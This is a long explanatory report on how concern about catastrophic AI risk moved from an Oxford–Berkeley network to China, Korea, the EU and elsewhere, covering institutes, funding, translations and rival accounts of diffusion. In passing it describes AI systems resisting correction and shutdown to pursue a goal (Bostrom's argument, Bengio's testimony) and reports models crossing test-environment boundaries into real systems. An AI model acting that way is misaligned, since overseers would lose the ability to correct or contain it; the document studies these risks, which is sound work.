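# How concern about catastrophic AI spread to institutions outside the English-speaking world

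## The concern, the network that first organised it, and how its spread can be measured

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or loss of control. The extreme case is existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Until 2023, a small group of institutes, funders and online forums in Britain and the United States did most of the organised work on the subject. Governments and research bodies in China, South Korea, the European Union and elsewhere have since taken up parts of the subject, some in law and some only in speeches.

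### What people fear

The simplest danger to picture is misuse, in which an AI system gives someone who wants to do harm a skill they lack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies. It reports that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons.

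AI can cause accidents without anyone intending harm. Current systems sometimes invent facts or write faulty code. These errors are usually a nuisance in a chat window, but they are more serious in an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, because a person may not be able to step in before they do damage.

Loss of control is the most disputed danger. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who chairs the assessment, explained one route to a US Senate committee in 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) reproduces his testimony. Developers give a system a goal that includes or implies keeping itself in operation, which amounts to a survival objective. If they have specified the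 goal badly and the system is powerful enough to exploit the loophole, the consequences could be severe, and people may get only a few chances to correct the mistake.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence published before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. Later events have made that judgement look less secure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) lists incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models crossed the boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems. These incidents were not loss of control as defined above, because the companies could still investigate and respond. The report still bases its case for catastrophic risk mainly on capability tests and expert judgement, and calls the likelihood uncertain.

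Concern about catastrophic AI differs from concern about bias, privacy or harmful content. A face-recognition system that fails more often on people with dark skin hurts identifiable people now, and engineers can measure how often it fails, whereas nobody can yet measure the harm from a system that has permanently escaped its operators' control. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt with injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers dealt mostly with anticipated risks from growing capabilities. The two sets overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Some of the contrast may come from the sampling, since AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and the researchers gathered many of the safety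 papers from a chosen list of organisations and individuals.

People use the word "safety" for different concerns about AI. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the plain reading that any research aimed at reducing harm from AI is safety research, then presents evidence that members of the AI safety community often speak and act as if the field were narrower. Governments also use the word loosely. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies or tries to reduce risks from advanced AI, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that some work mainly on privacy, bias or child abuse imagery and others on catastrophe. An observer can therefore learn rather little from the founding of a "safety institute" without reading its work programme.

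### The network up to 2023

The concern is much older than the network. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of the catastrophe of machine dominance. Wiener had no organisation to provide salaries, meeting places or younger people to carry on the work.

The Future of Humanity Institute provided some of that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it at Oxford in 2005, and *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of it. AI was at first one of several topics it studied. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind also spoke.

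*Superintelligence* gave the concern its standard argument. Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim, including a trivial one. Whatever the aim, staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing others from changing the aim would help to achieve it. A system far more capable than people would therefore have reason to resist correction and the means to do so. Bostrom adds that a system able to improve itself might reach that level quickly, leaving little time to react. Even the institute's associates disagreed about the speed. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2008 that progress would come from many competing systems, not from one that leapt ahead.

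Hanson's opponent in that debate was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000 under the name Singularity Institute. It was later based in Berkeley, where it worked on the mathematical question of how to specify a goal that a powerful system could safely pursue. The two men argued on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that began in 2006 as a project of the Oxford institute. Sandberg writes that LessWrong, the forum where much of the network's discussion took place, grew out of that blog. Cambridge gained a sister institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in 2012. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had been the Oxford institute's administrator.

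The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up in 2014, brought in researchers from outside this circle. It held influential conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Its first round of grants gave Oxford researchers $1.8 million. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave larger sums, including £1.6 million to the Oxford institute in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, dates its support for AI safety to 2015 and says it "jumpstarted" the field (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

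*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats all this as one "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and a way of producing knowledge. It identifies four activities that sustain the community: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Students could meet the ideas in a reading group, take career advice from the same circle and end up at an AI company. This arrangement was efficient but closed, and a foreign ministry or university had no obvious reason to read a forum like LessWrong. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built their own ecosystem escaped academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

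The concern reached its widest public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but leaders of Meta did not. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and the organisers wanted to open up discussion. Signatories did not have to agree on how extinction might come about, how soon, or what to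 do, which helped the statement gather names but limits what a signature can show about the signatory's views.

### Who belongs to the anglophone network

"The anglophone network" here means the linked institutes, funders, laboratories and forums, mostly around Oxford, Cambridge, London and the San Francisco Bay Area, that first organised work on catastrophic AI risk. Membership depends on shared staff, shared money and attendance at the same meetings. It has little to do with nationality, since Bostrom, Tegmark and Anders Sandberg are all Swedish by birth. The term also doesn't cover every English-speaking country.

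Bengio is hard to place inside or outside the network. He works at a French-speaking university in Montreal and made his name in mainstream machine learning. But he signed the 2023 statement, and he chairs an assessment whose secretariat is split between the British government's institute and Mila, the Quebec institute where he also works. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include Mila in their list of organisations that do AI safety research. These ties place him in the network from 2023 at the latest. When he persuades an official in Brasília or Seoul, it makes sense to count him as a channel for the concern and to look for uptake in what the official does next.

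Singapore, India and Kenya all use English officially but were outside the network that first organised the concern. Indian and Kenyan readers could buy *Superintelligence* in the original English in 2014, so a language barrier does not explain why comparable institutes did not develop there. Singapore's government has since taken up the subject seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Counting Singapore as part of the original network because it uses English would hide this spread. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' assessment, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties AI safety to inclusion and institutional readiness. Kenya nominated a member of the assessment's advisory panel, so its government takes part in the international discussion,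 but the nomination does not show what it does at home.

### Five steps of institutional uptake

Institutional uptake means how far the concern has entered a country's institutions. Five steps mark the distance:

1. Available texts. People can read about the concern in their own language or from authors they know. Wasil and Durgin cite a paper by computer scientists at Peking University, who warned that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI capability, would by default end in catastrophe.
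2. Organised people. Someone runs meetings, courses or a research group, as Concordia AI does in Beijing by convening discussions on safety.
3. Public statements by people of standing. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, signed the 2023 extinction statement.
4. A body with staff and a mandate. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and by December 2025 had published findings drawn from research on more than 30 systems.
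5. Binding duties on developers. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has imposed obligations on companies that supply general-purpose models.

A country can skip steps or be at several at once. The steps are ordered by how much commitment they require. A signature takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing further, and a translated book shows only that a publisher expected to sell copies. A budget requires more commitment because a finance ministry has to take the money from some other use, and usually has to do so again the next year. A legal duty requires still more because it binds companies that would rather not comply and stays in force after the minister who championed it has left.

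In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on frontier risks at the Bletchley Park summit in England, but by February 2025 only ten jurisdictions had launched an institute, according to Singer and colleagues. The World Internet Conference found a similar gap when it assessed the readiness of 24 countries for frontier AI risks. Sixteen had fairly stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only seven had comparably stable organisation, resources and will to carry out policy, and only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents. The assessment relies on public information and its writing group is Chinese, though Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former Oxford administrator, co-leads the programme behind it.

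Funding and laws can also be misleading measures of concern. Sandberg records that much of the £13.3 million grant to the Oxford institute went unspent because its faculty lacked the administrative capacity to hire and then froze hiring. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to carry out security assessments, but according to Singer and colleagues, these mainly target politically sensitive content. India and France announced their institutes in January 2025 without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. A country's place on the five steps therefore means little unless we know which risk the text, body or law addresses.

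### Timeline

Sandberg, Singer and colleagues and the World Internet Conference give most of these dates.

- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute holds its Puerto Rico conference, and Open Philanthropy begins to fund AI safety.
- 2021: China's science ministry publishes ethical norms that call for AI to remain under human control at all times.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement.
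- November 2023: Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration, and Britain and the United States announce the first AISIs.
- April 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes after a long dispute with its Oxford faculty.
- February 2025: The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's self-described counterpart to the AISIs, launches in Paris.
- August 2025: The EU's obligations for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
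- January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act enters into force.
- July 2026: In Shanghai, 29 countries sign an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- November 2026: The World Internet Conference publishes its assessment of 24 countries.

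## Four accounts of how the concern travelled

The five steps measure how far the concern has entered a country's institutions, but two countries can reach the same step by different routes. One government may found a safety institute because its scientists are frightened, and another because it wants an invitation to the next summit. The two institutes may look alike in their first year but will probably behave differently once money runs short or a domestic company objects to a test.

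There are four competing accounts of how the concern travelled. In the carrier account, it spread abroad through people, books, money and summits, and local people adapted it. In the local-origin account, scientists anywhere who think about very capable machines develop similar worries. In the advantage account, governments adopted the vocabulary to gain standing or a place in negotiations. In the bad-fit account, which comes mostly from critics, the concern is an export that suits few of the places it reaches and draws attention away from more immediate harms.

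### People carried it abroad

In their study of China's safety association, Singer and colleagues emphasise the carriers, the particular people who brought the concern to China. They treat the association as evidence that "international-borne ideas about AI safety can naturally diffuse across different political systems". In 2023 Chinese experts signed statements with Western colleagues and took part in the Bletchley Park summit. Some of these experts were policy entrepreneurs, people who use their standing and connections to get an idea into government policy. Fu Ying had been a vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan advises China's State Council. Academics often bring policy ideas to the Chinese leadership, so officials could receive a foreign idea as advice from someone they already trusted.

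The same study gives an example of adaptation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI developers pledged to write safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective measures. One Chinese company signed at the time, and two more joined in Paris the next year. When an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry issued a domestic version of the pledge, 17 companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

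*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* calls the anglophone network an "epistemic community", a term from political science. Haas (1992), introducing a special issue of *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, tests of valid knowledge and a policy project. They gain influence when governments are uncertain, often after a shock, because officials who cannot tell where their interests lie ask specialists to explain the problem. Conferences, journals and joint research can extend such a community across borders. Haas argues that members of an epistemic community, unlike those of an interest group, would withdraw from the policy debate if evidence undermined their beliefs about causes.

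The anglophone network meets the parts of this definition about values and a common project. It fits the part about agreed knowledge less well, since its members have disagreed for years about how soon danger would arrive and how likely it is. That may not disqualify it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler 1992) gives an American expert community a key role in the international spread of nuclear arms control, and suggests that this community was several factions united against shared rivals. Arms control is also an encouraging precedent for the carrier account, because the idea had to spread between hostile states.

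*How Ideas Spread* (Acharya 2004) describes localisation, in which local actors rebuild a foreign idea to fit beliefs and practices they already hold. They drop the parts that do not suit them and attach the rest to an existing rule. The paper criticises earlier scholars for treating the receiving country as a pupil, as a crude version of the carrier account would. It takes the concept from histories of Southeast Asian rulers, who borrowed Indian ideas of kingship to raise their own authority but kept their older belief in a ruler's innate spiritual energy. Localisation is more likely where existing institutions are respected but inadequate to a new problem, and where the idea has "insider proponents" whom the local audience does not see as serving outsiders. For example, Soviet supporters of a purely defensive military posture revived a defensive tradition from Soviet history so that they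 would not seem to be borrowing from the West. An idea that attacks a founding principle is less likely to be accepted. In the 1990s the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted a version of European "common security", but a proposal to loosen its rule against interference in members' affairs produced only weak instruments.

### It arose locally

Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote the study of China's association, has also made the case for local origin. Elmgren's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026) starts from the premise that people tend to feel anxious when the world changes in ways they can't control, whether they are Chinese, American or Brazilian. The essay's best evidence is a 2015 article by Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Huang argued that nothing fundamental prevented a machine "superbrain"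 from matching or surpassing the human brain, and that such a machine could work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve itself. He was hopeful about the result, but wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". Elmgren finds that these three sources roughly match an earlier Western division of AI safety into assurance, robustness and specification.

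Some Americans suspect that such statements are a show for foreigners. But Elmgren points out that most of the sources are in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, and that many are speeches given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. This is good evidence that the statements are not a show, but weaker evidence that the scientists reached their views independently. Huang's article appeared a year after *Superintelligence* and ended with a line from Alan Turing. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. He proposed that safety and capability should rise together along a 45-degree line shortly after METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a similar graph, which Elmgren thinks may have influenced him. Elmgren also finds it plausible that some experts speak up partly to join a global class of visionaries.

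The oddities in the Chinese papers may be better evidence of independence than the resemblances, because people who copied the Western literature would probably have copied its standard proposals too. The 2021 paper recommends evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values. One paragraph later it calls this extremely difficult and concludes that only emulating a whole brain would work. Elmgren reads this as the work of people who had not had to defend their ideas on a forum like LessWrong.

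### Governments wanted the standing

A scientist can be sincere while the ministry that funds their institute has other motives. By talking about catastrophic risk, a government can gain invitations, a part in writing standards and a reputation for responsibility, and a general declaration requires it to do almost nothing. Even Singer and colleagues judge that Beijing's support for the association "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation".

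A blunter version appeared on LessWrong in April 2023, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, by a user called Lao Mein who was writing from China. Some readers had taken new Chinese guidelines on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to restrain it. Lao Mein replied that the guidelines were "a PR statement" that nobody in China was discussing, and argued that rules for domestic nuclear power are not a strong signal that a country will give up nuclear weapons. Lao Mein added that Chinese scientists had learned which phrases Western journals like to see, so a sentence about AI risk in a paper proved little. One commenter objected that the post gave almost no evidence. Another reported that a Chinese magazine's interview with them about AI safety had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat. The post predates the Bletchley summit, so it can't show what officials thought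 afterwards.

Governments can copy one another without being cynical. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell identified three mechanisms that make organisations resemble each other. Coercive pressure comes from political influence and the need for legitimacy. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to imitate others. Normative pressure comes from the professions, whose members share training and standards. Any of these could produce a safety institute, even if its founders did not fear a catastrophe. A partner government may expect one, a ministry unsure what to do about frontier AI may copy Britain's, or advisers with similar backgrounds may recommend the same design.

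Governments can therefore adopt the name without adopting the purpose. Those that agreed in Seoul to form a network of institutes also undertook to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network*, each government decides for itself what that means and how its institute should work. In *From Safety to Innovation*, Iyer suggests that a "second wave" of institutes, especially in developing countries, might pursue innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety.

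### It fits badly

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. Orembo, who serves on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy, argues that a model can pass every frontier test and still cause harm in a country whose languages the testers never tried. Costa Rica's science minister made the related point at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that evidence about AI's risks is concentrated in the same places as AI infrastructure. Countries without testers therefore have to rely on measurements that others chose to make.

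The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI through these movements to Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that the language of "safety" helps AGI's builders evade accountability for present harms. They also argue, independently of this history, that engineers can properly test a system for safety only if it is designed for a defined task, which AGI is not. On this view, a country that adopts "safe AGI" as a goal wrongly assumes that such a system can be properly tested for safety.

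These critics want different things. Orembo calls the worries about deception, biological weapons and loss of control legitimate and proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, which is much closer to localisation than to refusal. The claim that the concern displaces nearer harms also needs evidence that money, staff or official attention moved from those harms to catastrophic risks. Orembo's examples show only that frontier tests leave out many everyday harms.

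### What each account leads one to expect

Evidence from China alone cannot show which account is right, because a single country can usually be made to fit several of them. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) criticises most research on such communities for focusing narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. The studies in Haas's issue used a better method. They compared policymakers in one country over time, and compared countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not. To be tested this way, each account has to imply something that a researcher could find to be false.

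| Account | Who spoke first? | What happens when outside money leaves? | Which way do new bodies face? | Do the words keep their meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | People with ties to the anglophone network, after contact with it | Groups shrink unless a local patron has taken them over | Outward at first, then inward as local backers adapt the idea | The core survives and the framing changes |
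| Local origin | Local scientists, before contact or without it | Little changes | Inward, towards the country's own laboratories and companies | The worry is recognisable, but the terms are local and sometimes odd |
| Advantage | Diplomats and ministries, around a summit or negotiation | Little changes while the state sees a benefit | Outward | The words stay in communiqués and thin out at home |
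| Bad fit | Outsiders and the people they fund | Work stops or turns to nearer harms | Outward, towards foreign funders and institutes | "Safety" comes to mean everyday harms, or remains a foreign term |

### The cruxes

An earlier foreign text doesn't prove borrowing, because both writers may have read Turing. This limits even priority in time, which seems the easiest of these to check because texts have dates. Proof of borrowing also wouldn't show who took the initiative. Historians of Southeast Asia met this problem long ago when explaining how Hindu ideas came from India. As Acharya recounts, some held that Indian conquest had brought the ideas and others that traders had, while Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers had sent for them. Later historians thought van Leur gave local initiative too much weight. A Chinese or Brazilian scientist who looks for Bostrom's argument and uses it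 for local purposes is in a similar position to those rulers.

Whether the concern survives without outside money shows whether it has local roots or depends on grants. Lao Mein reported in 2023 that Chinese supporters had spent more than five years on field-building (courses, fellowships, grants and events meant to bring people into AI safety) without producing a field. The one group then doing technical alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, relied on its founder's own money, which suggests real conviction, though on a tiny scale. Government money can disappear too. Singer and colleagues note that $3.8 million of the $11 million the United States committed to the network of institutes was to go through its Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration has largely dismantled. But survival doesn't distinguish local conviction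 from the pursuit of advantage, because a state will also fund work that brings it prestige.

Strong domestic measures are some evidence of sincere concern, because a government that only wants a seat in international talks has little reason to make its own companies do something expensive. Britain's institute began with £50 million a year, over 100 staff and plans to test models, whereas China's association had no visible staff or budget of its own in mid-2025 and a website only in English. But strong rules can address a different risk, as China's 2023 rules on generative AI do. Most countries also have no frontier developer to regulate. In Kenya the nearest equivalent would be duties on firms that import or deploy foreign models, and a sincere government might still lack the regulators to enforce them.

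Stability of meaning is the hardest crux to judge, because people can use the same phrase for different worries. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, told a conference in Wuzhen in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that present neural networks are difficult to control, not that losing control of AI would be catastrophic. A researcher who searched Chinese speeches for "loss of control" would count Zhang's remark as an early warning of catastrophe, and might miss Huang's "uncontrollability of consciousness", which is closer to one. Acharya's standard is useful here. Local actors may prune an idea as long as they keep its core, which in this case is mass harm from very capable systems. An institute that works only on privacy may do valuable work, but it has not localised that idea.

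The four accounts mostly concern different actors, so they can all be true of the same country. A scientist may become worried independently, meet the anglophone network at a conference and then persuade a ministry that mainly wants a place in international talks, while a civil society group asks why nobody is checking the welfare algorithm. Each account should also explain more in some countries than in others. Local origin is most plausible where there is a strong community of AI researchers, and bad fit is most plausible where a country imports its AI and its courts offer little redress.

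Motives can also change within a single institution. Haas observes that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails, but that the experts may still move policy towards goals the leaders did not have in mind. A ministry that founds an institute for prestige has to hire somebody to run it, and the most likely applicants are people who take the risk seriously.

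## What translated books and essays did, and what was lost in translation

### Whether to translate at all

In March 2018 Benjamin Todd's *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* advised people in effective altruism to put off most translation of their ideas. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many members of the anglophone network came through it. Todd had co-founded its careers organisation, 80,000 Hours. The argument was mainly about China, where Todd had lived for almost a year, but Todd thought much of it applied to other languages too, and more strongly the further a culture was from the English-speaking one.

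The first of his four reasons was what he called lock-in. A public message stays on websites and in newspaper archives, and first impressions are hard to correct. Many people still believed that 80,000 Hours was mainly about "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), although the organisation had often said this was usually not the best option. In China, a mistake could also attract the censors' attention.

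The first Chinese name for effective altruism, 有效利他主义, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign, and like a political ideology, because its last two characters are the "-ism" in the Chinese words for Marxism and socialism. One candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机 (literally "survival crisis"), differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*. Todd suggested that a Chinese text might quote Mozi, who wrote around 400 BC about concern for all people, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer.

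Todd's third reason was that the English texts were out of date. *Doing Good Better*, the movement's best-known introduction, focused on charity and global health, but by 2018 Todd and his colleagues considered global catastrophic risks more urgent.

Finally, he thought mass outreach a poor way to spread a complicated idea. He argued that a few committed people are worth more than a large, casual readership, giving the illustration that someone who puts in ten times the effort, ten times as effectively, has a hundred times the impact. He therefore thought organisers should start with conversations, build a community of around 100 people, and only then write texts and test them, which amounted to a plan for localisation.

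The replies were mixed. David Moss, who had helped survey the movement's local groups, objected that most of Todd's argument was against publicity, not translation. He said that leaders of small groups wanted texts in their own language to read together, and that anyone worried about accuracy should prefer a good translation to a local author's improvisation. Another respondent, drawing on the Effective Altruism Foundation's experience in Germany and Switzerland, sided with Todd. They noted that *Doing Good Better* and a book by Singer had come out in German while the more advanced material stayed in English, and that journalists kept returning to donations and to Singer's views on infanticide.

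A Czech organiser answered that waiting had drawbacks too. Attending a conference in Oxford to make the personal contacts Todd recommended would have cost more than a month's disposable income from an academic job, and volunteers with nothing to do might lose interest. A Chinese reader who lived in the West broadly agreed with Todd, but warned that the Chinese government closely watches foreign movements that recruit. Private meetings are not obviously safer there than a published text.

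Delays in translation can also let critics be the first to introduce an idea to readers. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. In 2022, a German web search for the term turned up articles in two major newspapers that portrayed the idea as unrealistic and possibly dangerous, but no explanation from its supporters.

In January 2022 Todd wrote that he might have been too negative about smaller and culturally closer countries, and that he wished he had stressed how important new languages were. He still wanted a capable team of native speakers to come first.

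In August 2022, Open Philanthropy sought translators for material that included courses on AI safety and AI governance. In *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, Rose and Waldmann (2022) accepted Todd's caution for politically difficult languages but saw no reason to hold back in French, Spanish or Japanese. The programme made about 40 grants worth $950,000 before it closed to part-time translators in November 2023 because the team could not manage so many small projects.

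By April 2025 the total had reached about $1,766,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. The money funded work in more than a dozen languages, including Portuguese, Japanese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Hindi. Chinese is not on the list. Its absence is consistent with the caution about politically difficult languages, but it may only mean that nobody suitable applied.

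### The books and their covers

Commercial publishers released translations of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* without waiting for this debate to be settled. Suhrkamp published it in German in 2014, the same year as the English original. Spanish and Polish editions followed in 2016, and DarkSide, a Brazilian publisher best known for horror, released a Portuguese one in 2018. The Russian book site LiveLib lists a 2015 edition on its page *Ник Бостром*, and a Taiwanese bookseller stocks the book in traditional Chinese characters.

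Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible* in 2019, proposing machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction. *New Translations of Human Compatible* (2021), from CHAI, the research centre Russell leads, lists four editions that appeared within two years. Chinese readers can also buy *Life 3.0*, by Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and *The Precipice*, on existential risk, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord.

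Publishers often changed the titles, as a selection put back into English shows.

| Original | Edition | Local title in English |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* | German, 2014 | Superintelligence: Scenarios of a Coming Revolution |
| | Polish, 2016 | Superintelligence: Scenarios, Strategies, Threats |
| | Chinese, traditional characters | Superintelligence: The Best Answer to AI Risk |
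| *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* | Turkish, 2021 | AI for Humanity: AI and the Problem of Control |
| | Korean, 2021 | How Shall We Make AI That Coexists with Humans? |
| | Japanese, 2021, and Chinese | AI: New Life |
| *The Precipice* | Chinese | The Perilous Cliff |

The German cover of Bostrom's book left out the dangers, and the Taiwanese cover advertised a solution that he does not claim to have. The Japanese and Chinese editions of Russell's book share the title AI新生, which suggests a birth more than a problem of control. The translations themselves may be entirely faithful, but far more people see the cover of a book like this than finish reading it.

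The hardest term to translate in the books was "existential risk". EA Japan, the Japanese effective altruism group, posted chapters of *The Precipice* in August 2023 and used 存亡リスク, roughly "survival-or-ruin risk". This and the Chinese "survival crisis" both convey extinction well, but they convey less of the other half of the definition, in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects. The English term is hardly clearer to readers who know "existential" only from existentialist philosophy. German supporters offered €250 for the best translation of "longtermism" and then surveyed Germans about the candidates. In Chinese even "safety" is ambiguous, since *anquan* also means security. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) blames this overlap for blurring extreme risks with matters such as political content control.

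Careful translation is slow. The Czech translation of *The Precipice* took 20 months, from October 2020 to May 2022. A professional literary translator drafted it alone in the first six months, and AI safety researchers then corrected passages that were elegant but scientifically imprecise.

Careless translation is hard to catch. A group translating this literature into Russian reported, in a reply to Rose and Waldmann, that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of the translators who sent in a trial passage. Most readers did not notice an error if the Russian read well. A small Open Philanthropy trial in Portuguese found no difference in quality between the best work by professionals and the best work by bilingual supporters, though only one person judged it.

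In China, some of the translators were also the network's own contacts. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia, wrote the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and advised AI authors on publishing in China, according to GovAI's profile *Brian Tse*. The Effective Altruism Forum account gpcn credits a growing group of people working on China and "global priorities" with helping to get *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* translated into Chinese. In its notice, the account still advises against broad outreach, so Todd's caution had survived among the translators.

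Catalogues list publishers and dates but not copies sold, so the evidence that these books were used is indirect. Yang (2016), in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*, warmly welcomed a book by the London roboticist Murray Shanahan in the state-owned *China Daily*, two months after DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. In 2021 the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible* was endorsed by Huang Tiejun, whose paper that year drew on *Superintelligence*, and by Zhang Hongjiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Zhang also discussed the book with its author, Stuart Russell, at a leading Chinese AI conference. These endorsements are better evidence of influence than sales figures would be, because scientists of that rank stake some of their reputation on a book when they recommend it.

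There is less evidence of what translations did elsewhere. *Translation*, an index on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists an unofficial Spanish translation of *The Precipice* from June 2023, a French translation project, and many Italian, Portuguese and Japanese articles. Most of the Italian and Japanese posts received no comments. But the forum's regular readers use English, so it is a poor place to look for the people these texts were meant to reach.

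Some translation also went from Chinese into English. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford who led China work in the Future of Humanity Institute's governance programme, translated a long essay on superintelligence by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. Ding's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, helped English readers place Zhao quickly, but the comparison also makes it easy to mistake Zhao's argument for an echo of Bostrom's. That is a problem for anyone using English translations to test the local-origin account.

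### Four essays in Chinese media

By 2025 Chinese editors were summarising English-language writing on AI risk within a day or so of publication, without a grant or an invitation. The best evidence comes from *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff 2026), which collects 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four essays. Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, studied the coverage as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. His supervisor, Oliver Guest, co-wrote the study of China's safety association, so some of the main evidence for the carrier account comes from a fairly small group of connected researchers.

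All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years. *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, calls for the United States to keep its lead through a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligent AI. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, presents a scenario in which the United States and China race each other. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, describes the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

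*AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology* each attracted more than 20 articles, while *Situational Awareness* attracted 13 and *Superintelligence Strategy* six. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates total readership at over a million for the first two works and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. The estimates are based on view counts, so someone who opened three summaries of *The Adolescence of Technology* may be counted three times.

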